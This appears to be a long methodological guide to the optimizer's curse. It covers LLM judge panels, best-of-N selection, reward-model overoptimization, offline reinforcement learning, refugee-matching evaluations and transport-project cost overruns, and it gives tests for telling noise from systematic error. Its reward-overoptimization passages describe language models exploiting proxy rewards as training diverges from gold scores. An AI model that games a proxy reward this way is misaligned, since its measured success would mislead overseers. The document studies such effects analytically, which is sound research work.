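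Ignoring the correlation can make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one side. In up to 28 percent of the sets, the difference was significant when they treated every vote as independent but not when they treated each pair as one observation.

Judges built on related models tend to share more errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shops, and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel was still more accurate than any single member. But on one of the data sets that Hossain and colleagues used, errors correlated no more within a family than between families.

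In other studies, the panel did worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen models multiple-choice questions, and the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. Correlated errors are one possible reason, but a majority vote among models of unequal accuracy can do worse than the best model even when their errors are independent. The comparison also slightly overstates the best model's advantage, since its score is the highest of fifteen on the same questions.

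Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of gold labels, which can show which judges fail together. But knowing about a shared error is not enough to remove it. Kohli tried established ways of weighting the nine votes, including weights based on the correct answers, and they closed at most 11 percent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, no weighting could have produced the right answer, because no judge had voted for it.

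## Does the overestimate change when the distribution of cases changes?

An estimator can be accurate on one kind of case and badly wrong on another. For example, an agent might overestimate its choices by ten points on short programs and by thirty on long ones. Measuring the overestimate on different kinds of cases can therefore show where the agent's errors arise. It is less useful for showing whether they are noise or systematic error, because unfamiliar cases can increase both.

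### Running the test

The analyst keeps the estimator and the number of options fixed and changes only the kind of case. Usually, only one of the two sets of cases resembles the data the estimator learned from. In each set, the analyst gold-labels a random option and the chosen option from every decision. As before, the random options give the offset b for that set, and the chosen options give the total overestimate. The options' true values should be about equally spread out in both sets, since options with closer true values lead to a larger overestimate even if the estimator's errors are the same.

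The two sets may also differ in their mix of cases. Suppose that in both sets the agent overestimates the short programs it chooses by 6 points and the long ones by 16. If short programs make up 80 percent of the familiar set and 20 percent of the unfamiliar one, the average overestimate is 8 points in the first and 14 in the second. The analyst can reweight the familiar cases to match the unfamiliar mix, counting each short program a quarter as much and each long one four times as much. This raises the familiar average to 14, so the mix explains the whole difference. If a gap remained, it would mean the estimator is worse on unfamiliar programs even at the same length.

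### How choosing changes the distribution

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a language model's cases can move away from its reward model's training data. The prompts may change, or the language model may answer the same prompts differently. Optimization causes the second change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimization can lead the language model to answers that were rare or absent in the training data, where the reward model's measured accuracy guarantees little.

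*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked such a change by training a language model on medical questions, with a checklist of criteria as the reward, and testing it on different medical questions. The proxy score and the gold score rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2 percent and declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. But longer training also means stronger selection, as a larger N does in best-of-N, so the growing gap does not show how much of the error comes from the new kind of answer.

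Matched cases can help separate noise from systematic error. Suppose a coding agent repeatedly scores sixteen programs and picks the one with the highest score. The winners are mostly long and full of comments, and their scores are 11 points too high. The analyst then looks for programs that match the winners in length and number of comments but were not selected by score. If their scores are also 11 points too high, the agent overrates that kind of program and would do so even if it had only one to judge. If their scores are right on average, the winners' scores were too high because of luck or some feature that the analyst did not match. Matching on the score itself would defeat the purpose because it would repeat the selection.

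The analyst can make the same comparison by reweighting random programs so that each feature is as common among them as among the winners. Neither method works for features that no random program has. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same point about agents that learn from recorded experience, where reweighting cannot reconstruct an action that is missing from the record.

### An error that unlimited data cannot remove

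Firms, hospitals and public agencies often estimate a model from past data, use it to choose better decisions, and then use a model to predict the benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) calls this last step model-based evaluation. The paper's search of a decade of *Management Science* found 55 papers that reported an improvement from decisions optimized on past data. All but two relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 used the same model to choose and to evaluate. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately.

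Their first example shows why accuracy is not enough. An agent chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at level 0.99, then drops to 0 at level 1. The data are unlimited, noise-free and spread evenly over all levels. The analyst fits a straight line through zero to these data. Its least-squares slope is (1 + t₀)/2, where t₀ is the position of the peak, so the slope here is 0.995. The agent therefore picks level 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0.

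The usual checks would not catch this. Bastani and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most about 0.02, and for these numbers it is 0.0033. The line explains 96 percent of the variance in outcomes. Over random levels the average error is −0.0025, so there is practically no offset. Nearly all the squared error comes from the top one percent of levels, which is where the agent goes.

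The same line shows how the distribution-change test works. An agent that picks the best-looking of ten random levels from the whole range overestimates that level by 0.04 on average. With the same estimator and ten levels drawn from between 0.9 and 1, the overestimate is 0.37. Drawing a hundred levels from the whole range leads to the same error, with an overestimate of 0.36, because about ten of them lie between 0.9 and 1.

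The cause is misspecification, because no straight line through zero can follow the true curve. Refitting the line to new data would produce the same line, so this is option-specific systematic error with no noise. Bastani and colleagues admit that a cliff at 0.99 is artificial, but they argue that real problems, with many features instead of one, leave more room for errors of this kind.

### Why splitting the data can repeat the error

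A more flexible model could follow the curve, but it would need regularization, a penalty that stops it from fitting chance patterns. Regularization creates its own error. In the second example, an agency sends refugees to city A or city B. Each person has a characteristic x, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The person's outcome in either city is x plus noise, so no assignment can improve the average. In the past, the agency sent almost everyone to B.

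The model predicts the outcome from x, an indicator for city B, and the product of the two, which lets the effect of x differ between the cities. For people in B, x and the product are equal, so the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, which is one. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Since ½² + ½² is less than 1² + 0², it sets each of these two coefficients to ½. The predictions for B are then right, but for A the model predicts x/2, which is too high for anyone whose x is below zero.

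An agent that follows the model sends exactly those people to A. It overestimates the outcome by an average of 0.20 across everyone. If it had sent random people to A, the errors would have averaged zero.

A common safeguard is to split the data, train a model on each half, and use one to choose and the other to evaluate the choices. If the first model's errors were noise, the second would not share them. Here, though, the penalty divides the effect in the same way in both halves, so the second model also predicts a gain that does not exist. It can only predict the outcomes that people would have had in A, because the second half of the data does not contain them.

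Bastani and colleagues prove that this can persist as the data grow, with the false gain staying close to 0.20 even as the prediction error tends to zero and separately trained models come to agree. However, their proof lets the share of people in A shrink as the data grow. If that share were fixed and the penalty faded as the sample grew, the two effects could be distinguished with enough data. The error from regularization would then disappear, but the error from using a straight line would not shrink.

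### The refugee-matching simulation

Two published studies used model-based evaluation to estimate that better matching of refugees to locations would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation of the same problem in which no gain was possible. It had 43 locations, with personal characteristics and historical placements drawn at random to match published American figures. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Since every assignment had to fill the same places, expected employment was the same for all of them.

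The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used those models to assign 1,000 more. When they used gradient-boosted trees, as one of the published studies did, model-based evaluation showed a gain of around 60 percent. The false gains were smaller with LASSO, a regularized regression, and with honest random forests, which average many decision trees. Inverse probability weighting, which uses only observed outcomes, was right on average but too noisy to show that the gains were false.

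The researchers then retrained each kind of model on 250 resampled versions of the training data and used these models to evaluate the original assignment. The regression's false gain did not shrink. For the boosted trees it shrank but stayed large, and for the forests it mostly disappeared. This suggests that the regression's false gain came mainly from systematic error and that noise contributed a good deal to the other two. But each resampled data set contains about 63 percent of the original people, so it repeats some of the original noise, and the false gain that remained cannot all be counted as systematic error.

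Other settings of the simulation changed which model did worst. A false gain in a simulation also doesn't prove that the published matching methods fail in reality. One of the two teams has since begun to evaluate its method without a model, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising.

### Agents that learn from recorded experience

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns the value of actions from a fixed record of past experience and cannot try actions itself. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, found that such agents assign unrealistic values to actions the record does not cover, which they called extrapolation error.

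One experiment comes close to a pure change of distribution. Two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same growing record of experience. One agent chose the actions that went into the record, and the other only learned from it. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. The record matched the acting agent's choices but not the passive agent's. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried the action and recorded the disappointing result, but the passive agent could not test its estimates this way.

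According to Fujimoto and colleagues, extrapolation error can be upward or downward, but it becomes a persistent overestimate when the agent takes the maximum over its value estimates. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained agents on expert data for a simulated running robot to test whether more data would help. The agents' value estimates were large and positive while their actual returns were negative, and adding data did not close the gap. More data should have reduced ordinary sampling noise, but additional expert data still contains no examples of the actions that experts avoid.

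*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows where the overrated actions lie. In its experiments, the recorded actions averaged 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. The estimates kept rising beyond the data, much as the straight line did in the treatment example.

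Errors of this kind also accumulate, because the agent builds its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the value error at a state is exactly the sum of the one-step errors along the rest of the route. Without discounting, an error of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10 over a hundred steps. The analyst therefore also needs to hold task length fixed, because longer tasks may raise the overestimate even if every step in them is familiar.

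*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) still describes overoptimistic values for unfamiliar actions as a central challenge of the field. It adds that value learning over long tasks is a bottleneck, and that recent studies often attribute final performance to how well the agent turns its value estimates into behaviour.

### Reward models on harder problems

Some reward models score unfinished solutions, and users often read the score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Know What You Don't Know* by having each language model complete its unfinished solutions many times. They used MATH500, a set of competition problems that resembles the reward model's training data, and AIME, a harder contest that does not. The table gives the expected calibration error for four of their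 six language models. Most of this error came from overestimates.

| Language model | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The researchers did not pick these solutions by score, so the table shows a change in the offset rather than a selection effect. But the two problem sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. R1-Qwen-7B solved 76 percent of the MATH500 problems but 14 percent of the AIME problems, so part of the increase may be the usual overconfidence on hard questions. Llama-3.2-1B failed most problems in both sets, and its calibration error hardly changed.

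In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) varied the difficulty within one collection of mathematics problems. Their company's judge model estimates the probability that an answer is right, without access to the correct answer. During training on 5,584 problems, its average estimate stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. In a separate run on 1,758 of the same problems, those that the language model mostly failed, the judge instead overestimated accuracy, with an average estimate of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17.

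This could happen even if the judge treated both sets alike. Suppose a judge scores right answers 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.15, however hard the problem. Where 60 percent of the answers are right, its estimates average 0.54, which is six points too low. Where 17 percent are right, they average 0.26, which is nine points too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated their judge on answers of which 36 percent were right, so errors in both directions are unsurprising. Reweighting the full set so that 17 percent of the answers were right would show how much of the change comes from the proportions alone. Some of it probably has another cause, because the judge's AUROC was also lower on the hard problems (0.89 against 0.96), although ranking answers is harder when all the problems are difficult.

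Among high-scoring answers, which are the ones an agent would choose, the same judge also overestimated programs more than mathematics answers. Before calibration, mathematics answers with a score above 0.9 were right 87 percent of the time, and programs 74 percent of the time. The overestimate was thus between 3 and 13 percentage points for mathematics and between 16 and 26 for programs. The error is systematic if, as Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest, a judge that reads a program without running it cannot detect the rare inputs on which the program fails.

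Accuracy on one kind of case is often a poor guide to performance on another. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared ten reward models, treating each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The success of best-of-N on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with its accuracy on coding prompts. Changes in wording can matter as much as changes in topic. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), two types of reward model correctly ordered about 97 percent of familiar pairs of mathematics answers. When the tokens in the answers changed, one type scored 99 percent and the other fell to 52 percent, close to guessing.

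### Reweighting as evidence of systematic error

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain the harm from optimizing a reward model in the same terms as the straight-line example. A reward model that cannot match human preferences everywhere fits them best on the answers it was trained on. As the language model's answers change, a different fit would be better, but even unlimited labels on the old answers would not produce it.

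Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. The weight of a comparison between answers y₁ and y₂ is

w = [π_new(y₁)/π_old(y₁)] × [π_new(y₂)/π_old(y₂)]

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the original and the current language model give to an answer. If the current model is twice as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. This requires no new answers or labels, yet it led to better results in summarization and chat.

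Weighting normally makes an estimate noisier, because a few comparisons get large weights. If it still improves the outcome, the original reward model probably had a systematic error on the new answers. If it doesn't, that proves little, because the added noise could have cancelled the benefit. The weights always exist in theory, since a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but an answer with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to appear among 100,000 comparisons.

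### When unfamiliar cases are also noisier

An overestimate that grows on unfamiliar cases can come from noise as well as systematic error, because an estimator has less data on those cases and its estimates can be noisier. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in learning from recorded experience, estimates for unfamiliar actions are more uncertain and tend to have larger errors, which an agent will exploit if it takes the maximum estimate.

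The coding agent with noisy scores overestimates the best of sixteen versions by 11.3 points. If its noise doubles from 8 to 16 points on a new kind of task, the growth formula gives an overestimate of 26.5 points. The table shows two other changes that would have the same effect.

| On the unfamiliar tasks | Random versions | Chosen versions | Chosen versions, estimated again from fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
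| The noise doubles | 0 | 26.5 | 0 |
| The grader's bias toward certain formats is twice as large as the usual noise | 0 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| An offset of 15.2 points joins the usual noise | 15.2 | 26.5 | 15.2 |

Here too, random versions reveal only the offset. An overestimate that stays the same on new cases doesn't settle the question either, because a systematic error can persist across them. For example, a grader may favour a format in every kind of program.

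A repeat measurement can distinguish noise from systematic error if it redraws everything that luck could have affected. For scores from practice tasks, this means drawing new tasks of the unfamiliar kind. For a learned estimator, the analyst has to train a second one in the same way, on an independent sample of the same size from the same source, and use it to score the options that the first one chose. On average, the part of the overestimate that disappears was noise, and the part that remains is systematic error for that source and training method.

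Sample splitting can therefore help diagnose an overestimate, even though it doesn't protect against one. If two models trained on separate halves of the data both estimate the same false gain, noise is not the cause. But each half is smaller than the full sample, so splitting overstates the noise of an estimator trained on all the data, and may also overstate the effect of regularization.

If the overestimate persists, the analyst can train on larger samples from the same source. An error from regularization should shrink as the sample grows, but an error from misspecification or unrecorded actions will not. To tell the last two apart, the analyst needs to add gold-labelled examples of the unrecorded actions to the training data. These examples can correct an error caused by missing data, but a model that is too simple will fit them only by becoming less accurate on other cases.

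## Can the source be found when outcomes are known only for chosen options?

An agent usually learns the outcome of the action it took, but not what the rejected actions would have led to. A ministry that builds one of ten proposed bridges finds out what that bridge costs, but not what the other nine would have cost. The tests so far have relied on gold labels for random options, because the average error on those options gives the constant offset b. Without those labels, an analyst sees only the total overestimate for chosen options, which combines b with any errors that made those options more likely to be chosen. This problem is central to a long dispute about the cost of roads, railways and bridges.

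### Honest error or deception

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares forecast and final costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, using the forecast on which the decision to build was based. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 percent of the projects. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, with 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. An overrun means that the project's value was overestimated, because the forecast cost was too low.

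The researchers argue by elimination. Honest technical errors should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve, but the overruns had done neither in 70 years. Optimism would explain the direction of the overruns, but the researchers doubted that a whole profession could stay optimistic for decades without learning. That left deliberate misrepresentation by people who wanted their projects to go ahead, though the researchers did not claim final proof. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013; first published in 2009) adds evidence from interviews. A British planner explained that planners often know a budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

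Later work by the same group emphasises optimism more. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) analysed 2,062 public projects and found average cost overruns from 24 percent for roads to 85 percent for dams. They conclude that the main problem is bias rather than error, because errors tend to cancel out.

Forecast errors cancel out over all proposals if they average zero. But these samples contain only projects that someone decided to build, and low forecasts of cost helped get them built. The tiny p-values in both studies rule out a chance pattern among built projects, but they are not evidence about the forecasts for rejected ones.

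### Overruns from unbiased forecasts

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, made this objection with a simple model. Each proposal has a true payoff X and a forecast Y, and over all proposals the forecasts are right on average. The agency builds a project if its forecast is far enough above a threshold c, though other influences, such as politics, can tip the decision either way. The paper states four propositions:

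1. On average, the agency overestimates the projects it builds.
2. Raising the threshold makes this overestimate larger.
3. If each forecast is the true payoff plus an independent error, the overestimate among built projects falls as their actual payoff rises.
4. If better projects tend to get higher forecasts, built projects are better on average than random proposals, and a higher threshold increases this advantage.

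The first is the optimizer's curse for an agency that picks many projects at once, which alone refutes the argument that honest errors must scatter around zero.

All four propositions hold if payoffs, forecast errors and other influences are independent, normally distributed and additive. The paper's claims are more general, but its proofs hold some quantities fixed while the threshold rises, although a higher threshold also changes which kinds of project are accepted. Suppose half the proposals are worth about 0 and half about 100, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 8. At a threshold of 10, some worthless projects are accepted by luck, and the average overestimate is 1.3. At a threshold of 50, almost none are accepted and the overestimate disappears, contrary to the second proposition. The last part of the fourth proposition fails when errors have heavy tails, for the same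 reason that best-of-N can get worse as N grows.

The first proposition also needs a stronger assumption, that forecasts are right on average at every level of true payoff. An agency that shrinks its forecasts correctly breaks this assumption, because it underrates its best proposals and overrates its worst. Its forecasts are still right on average, both for all proposals and for the projects it builds. Persistent overruns therefore show that the forecasters, even if they were honest, failed to allow for the selection that would follow.

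Flyvbjerg's article also makes a selection argument. Its title refers to the idea that the projects that look best on paper get built, and that these have the most exaggerated forecasts. Both sides therefore agree that choosing favours inflated forecasts, but they disagree about what inflated them. The source of the inflation also matters for the fourth proposition. If promoters of bad projects exaggerate most, better projects may no longer get higher forecasts, and the agency could do worse than by picking at random.

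### How large an overrun can selection produce?

Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals considered for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the recorded benefits and costs as the true ones and multiplied them by random errors to create forecasts, without adding any optimism or deception. They then picked the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs.

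When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the forecasts for the chosen projects understated costs and overstated benefits by about 15 percent each. At 50 percent, both figures rose to around 30 percent. Stronger competition also increased the overestimate. When the researchers copied the list until it had 4,610 proposals, set the standard deviation to 40 percent and picked the top tenth, forecast costs were almost 40 percent too low and forecast benefits almost 30 percent too high. Making the proposals more alike increased the overestimate too. Even so, the chosen projects had a much better average ratio of benefits to costs than the full list.

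Eliasson and Fosgerau compare these results with a survey of 21 studies, in which average overruns ranged from zero to 50 percent. Selection alone can produce overruns of that size, so their size proves neither deception nor innocence. When 100 projects are chosen from 461, selection produces an average overrun of 28 percent only if the forecast errors have a standard deviation of nearly 50 percent. Nobody knows whether the forecasts for the 258 transport projects were that noisy, or how many proposals were rejected for each one chosen.

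The two researchers say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that substantial evidence of deliberate deception exists. Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that selection could make honest forecasts look biased. They call the problem difficult and sometimes impossible to treat statistically, because unbuilt projects have no final cost. Given this concession, their conclusion that bias is the main problem does not follow from their cost data. The interviews are better evidence of misrepresentation, but they cannot show how much of the average overrun it causes.

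### A prediction about the best projects

The third proposition offers a test that needs data only on built projects. A project with a low true payoff passes the threshold only if its forecast is much too high, whereas a project with a high true payoff can pass even if its forecast is too low. The overestimate should therefore be largest for the projects with the lowest actual payoffs. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest checking this by regressing the overestimate on the actual payoff, but they did not run the regression.

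The following table shows the results the regression would give if forecast errors had a standard deviation of 8 and the agency built everything with a forecast of at least 10. In the last column, someone has also added 5 to every forecast.

| Actual payoff | Overestimate with honest forecasts | Overestimate with 5 added to every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
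| 26 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

Both columns fall, so a downward slope cannot rule out an added systematic error. The bottom row is more useful because almost all projects this good would have passed anyway, so selection hardly affects their average error, which is close to b. In practice, this test requires many excellent projects, and forecast errors must be no different for excellent projects than for mediocre ones.

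A downward slope is not even firm evidence of selection, because forecasters who pull every forecast toward the middle would overrate bad projects and underrate good ones in a randomly chosen set. Errors in measuring the outcome have a similar effect, because recording too low a payoff makes the overestimate look too large. Flyvbjerg and Bester, for instance, have to use first-year benefits instead of benefits over a project's whole life. A flat line would be more surprising. If the errors are independent of the payoffs and the payoffs are measured well, it suggests that noise had little influence on the choice.

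### Adding the same percentage to every forecast

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which adjusts a forecast using the overruns of similar past projects. For British rail projects, he recommends adding 40 percent to the cost forecast if investors accept an even chance of an overrun, and 68 percent if they accept only a one-in-ten chance. A £4 billion forecast would rise by £1.6 billion in the first case and £2.7 billion in the second.

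Such an uplift can make budgets right on average whether past overruns came from selection, optimism or lies, as long as the same causes remain equally strong. It does not help an agency choose among similar projects, because raising every cost forecast by 40 percent lowers every ratio of benefits to costs by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that different uplifts for different classes of project can improve the choice if the agency knows the average error of each class.

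A uniform uplift can still change how much the agency builds. A project with benefits of 130 and a forecast cost of 100 looks worthwhile, but not once the uplift raises the forecast to 140. If the agency keeps the same minimum benefit-cost ratio, the uplift has the same effect as raising that minimum. Selection becomes stricter, so an uplift based on past overruns may no longer be large enough.

### Following projects from the first plan

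The measured overrun depends heavily on which forecast is compared with the final cost. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) follows 292 Swedish projects from when they first entered the national investment plan, which covers twelve years and is revised every four. The data include unfinished projects, which removes one source of selection.

Cost estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between first inclusion and the decision to start construction, but by only about 7 percent from then until completion. In a partly overlapping set of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were 4 percent above the estimate at the go-ahead decision, with a median of 1 percent.

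The early increases were uneven. About 70 percent of projects became more expensive, but half had increases of 20 percent or less, and a minority with enormous increases raised the average. The most common change was close to zero, which suggests to Eliasson that early estimates give a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost.

A planner who always states the most likely cost would make a systematic error without optimism or deceit. Suppose final costs follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and the logarithm of cost has a standard deviation of 0.55. Then 71 percent of projects will cost more than the planner's estimate, and the average overrun will be 57 percent. Both figures are close to the Swedish ones, but the median overrun would be 35 percent, well above the observed 20 percent. The planner's error would recur in every new estimate, so it belongs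 to b.

According to Eliasson, the main problem is that early decisions lock planners in. The Swedish government can drop a project at several points, but it usually removes fewer than a handful each time it revises the plan. It therefore effectively chooses a project when the project enters the plan, using estimates made before anyone has settled the design or examined the soil. Once a project is safe, its planners have less reason to look for savings, and landowners and municipalities can demand costly additions in return for their cooperation. Part of the 60 percent may therefore be growth in the project itself.

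The accuracy of the late estimates fits the selection account, because the agency cancels almost no projects at that stage, so the estimates barely affect which ones go ahead. It is also evidence against a general tendency among Swedish planners to underestimate costs. But it does not show what went wrong earlier, because the data only cover projects that had already been selected for the plan. Eliasson writes that nobody knows whether optimism contributes much, and considers that question less important than making it possible to cancel projects when their costs rise.

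### Estimating the chosen projects again

Outcomes for chosen projects can partly show where the error came from if someone estimates those projects a second time. Before construction starts, a new team could do this with the same methods and in the same detail, but from new surveys and without seeing the first estimates. As with the coding agents' scores, the error that remains in the second estimates is systematic, and the rest was noise.

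A second estimate cannot separate b from the option-specific systematic errors that the choice favoured. To separate them, the analyst needs to know how accurate the agency's forecasts are on projects it would normally reject.

### Weighting outcomes by the chance of being chosen

Inverse probability weighting can supply this if every proposal had some chance of going ahead and someone recorded that chance. A chosen project that had a one-in-ten chance stands for ten proposals like it, so its error counts ten times. With N proposals, the average error over all of them is estimated by

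(1/N) × sum over chosen projects of (error_i / p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the agency would choose project i. A proposal's error enters the sum with probability p_i and is divided by p_i when it does, so on average each proposal contributes exactly its own error.

Suppose an agency has 100 equally good proposals. It overestimates the payoff of half of them by 10 million each and underestimates the payoff of the rest by the same amount.

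| | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 50 | 50 |
| Probability of going ahead | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected number built | 45 | 5 |
| Weight of each built project | 1.11 | 10 |
| Weighted sum of errors, in millions | +500 | −500 |

The built projects fall short of their forecasts by 8 million on average, but the weighted errors average to zero, so b is zero and the whole overestimate comes from selection. If promoters had added 3 million to every forecast without changing the probabilities, the built projects would fall short by 11 million on average, and the weighted average error would be 3 million, the amount they added.

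Weighting does not show whether the other 8 million come from noise or from systematic error that differs between projects. If some promoters exaggerate more than others, the average exaggeration appears in b, while the differences between promoters appear in the part due to selection. Separating those differences from noise requires the second estimate.

This method's main weakness is high variance, which made it too noisy to be useful in the refugee-matching simulation. A proposal with error d that is chosen with probability p adds d²(1 − p)/p to the variance of the weighted sum, which is 9d² when p is 0.1 and 99d² when p is 0.01. In the example, the estimate of b has a standard deviation of about 2 million. The standard deviation would be 7 million if the unattractive proposals had a 1 percent chance of being built and the attractive ones a 99 percent chance. The agency would then build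 none of the unattractive proposals in 61 percent of cases, and in those cases the estimate would be about 5 million instead of zero.

Weighting cannot help with an agent that always takes the highest estimate, because every other option has zero probability of being chosen. Reconstructing probabilities afterwards is also risky, because choices that look random may depend on the error the analyst wants to measure. For example, an analyst might treat political influence on project selection as random when a minister backed a project because of private advice that its forecast was too cautious.

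### The price of random choices

A safer method is to have the agent pick at random in a small share of decisions and record which decisions those were. The average error of the random picks estimates b without any weights. For example, if the coding agent with noisy scores picks at random among its sixteen versions in 5 percent of 320 decisions, the analyst gets sixteen random picks, enough to estimate b with a standard error of 2 points. A random version is on average 6.4 points worse than the one with the highest score, so these picks lower the average pass rate over all 320 decisions by about 0.3 points.

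Choosing at random does little harm when the agent can discard a bad version. But a ministry can't discard a bridge, so choosing among bridges at random could waste billions. It could restrict the lottery to proposals that nearly tie at the top of its list, where a wrong choice would waste less money. However, proposals reach the top partly because of their errors, so their average error would not be b.

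A ministry could instead pick rejected proposals at random and develop them to the go-ahead stage without building them. The Swedish estimates at that stage were within a few percent of final costs on average, so they could stand in for outcomes.

Noise and systematic error predict different costs for the rejected proposals. In the simulation with 461 proposals, errors average about zero over the whole list, so if the 100 chosen projects cost 15 percent more than forecast, the 361 rejected ones would have cost about 4 percent less. If planners underestimate costs throughout the list, the rejected proposals should become more expensive too. If the changes in cost have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, a sample of 100 rejected proposals would estimate the average change with a standard error of four points.

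Planning on this scale is expensive. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that the traffic forecast alone can cost several hundred thousand euros for the largest projects. The comparison would also be fair only if planners and municipalities did not know which proposals were included for the test, because no one would negotiate for a better noise barrier on a railway they knew would not be built.

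## Which remedy does each test result point to?

An agent can have several kinds of error at once, and a remedy for one may leave the others unchanged or make them larger. A useful diagnosis therefore has to show how much each kind contributes to the overestimate.

### One complete diagnosis

Suppose a coding agent scores sixteen versions of a program and ships the one with the highest score. The versions' true pass rates average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Easy practice tasks make every score 5 points too high, so b = 5. The grader favors certain formats, which adds an option-specific systematic error with a standard deviation of 6 points, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 8 points. There is no shared error, and all the terms are normal and independent. The analyst does not know any of these numbers.

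Random versions score 5.0 points above their gold labels, and this is the offset. The chosen version's overestimate rises from 5.0 points with one version to choose from to 12.3 with four and 17.5 with sixteen. Choosing among sixteen therefore adds 12.5 points, which could be noise or systematic error. To find out which, the analyst has the same grader score each winner again on fresh practice tasks.

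| Measurement of the winner of sixteen | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| First score | 80.0% |
| Fresh score | 72.0% |
| Gold label | 62.5% |

The fresh score is 8.0 points lower than the first, so noise accounts for 8.0 points of the 17.5-point overestimate. Of the remaining 9.5 points, 5.0 come from the offset and 4.5 from option-specific systematic error. Repeating the measurements on another kind of task would show whether the three figures hold there too.

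Shrinkage based on repeat measurements removes no more of the overestimate than a fresh score does. If the agent scores all its versions twice, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.68, because true quality and the grader's taste both recur: (10² + 6²)/(10² + 6² + 8²) = 136/200. Shrinkage then keeps 0.68 of the winner's 25-point lead over the average score of 55, which revises its score to 72.0. But only 100/200, or 0.50, of the lead reflects true quality. Keeping half of it gives 67.5, and subtracting the 5-point offset gives the true quality of 62.5. Shrinkage based on repeats therefore leaves in 4.5 points of option-specific systematic error as well as the offset.

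Gold labels supply the right fraction. If the analyst fits a straight line that predicts gold labels from scores, the line is

gold label = 50 + 0.50 × (score − 55)

and it corrects the winner whether the agent chose it from four versions or from sixteen.

### Matching results to remedies

The next table lists the patterns an analyst may find. Several can occur together, as they do in this agent.

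| Test results | Likely source | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Random options come out as much too high as chosen ones | Constant offset | Recalibrate on gold labels |
| The overestimate grows with the number of options, and a fresh score of the winner removes the growth | Noise | Measure more, shrink, use a second estimate, or compare fewer options |
| The overestimate grows with the number of options, and a fresh score repeats it | Option-specific systematic error | Gold-label chosen cases and repair the estimator |
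| The overestimate is small on familiar cases and large on unfamiliar ones | Noise or systematic error outside the known cases | Stay near known cases, choose pessimistically, or collect data on the new ones |
| The true value of the chosen option falls as options are added | Large errors among high-scoring options, random or systematic | Cap the number of options until the estimator is better |
| All options in a decision are too high or too low together, but the errors cancel over many decisions | Shared error | Improve the common input before deciding whether to act |

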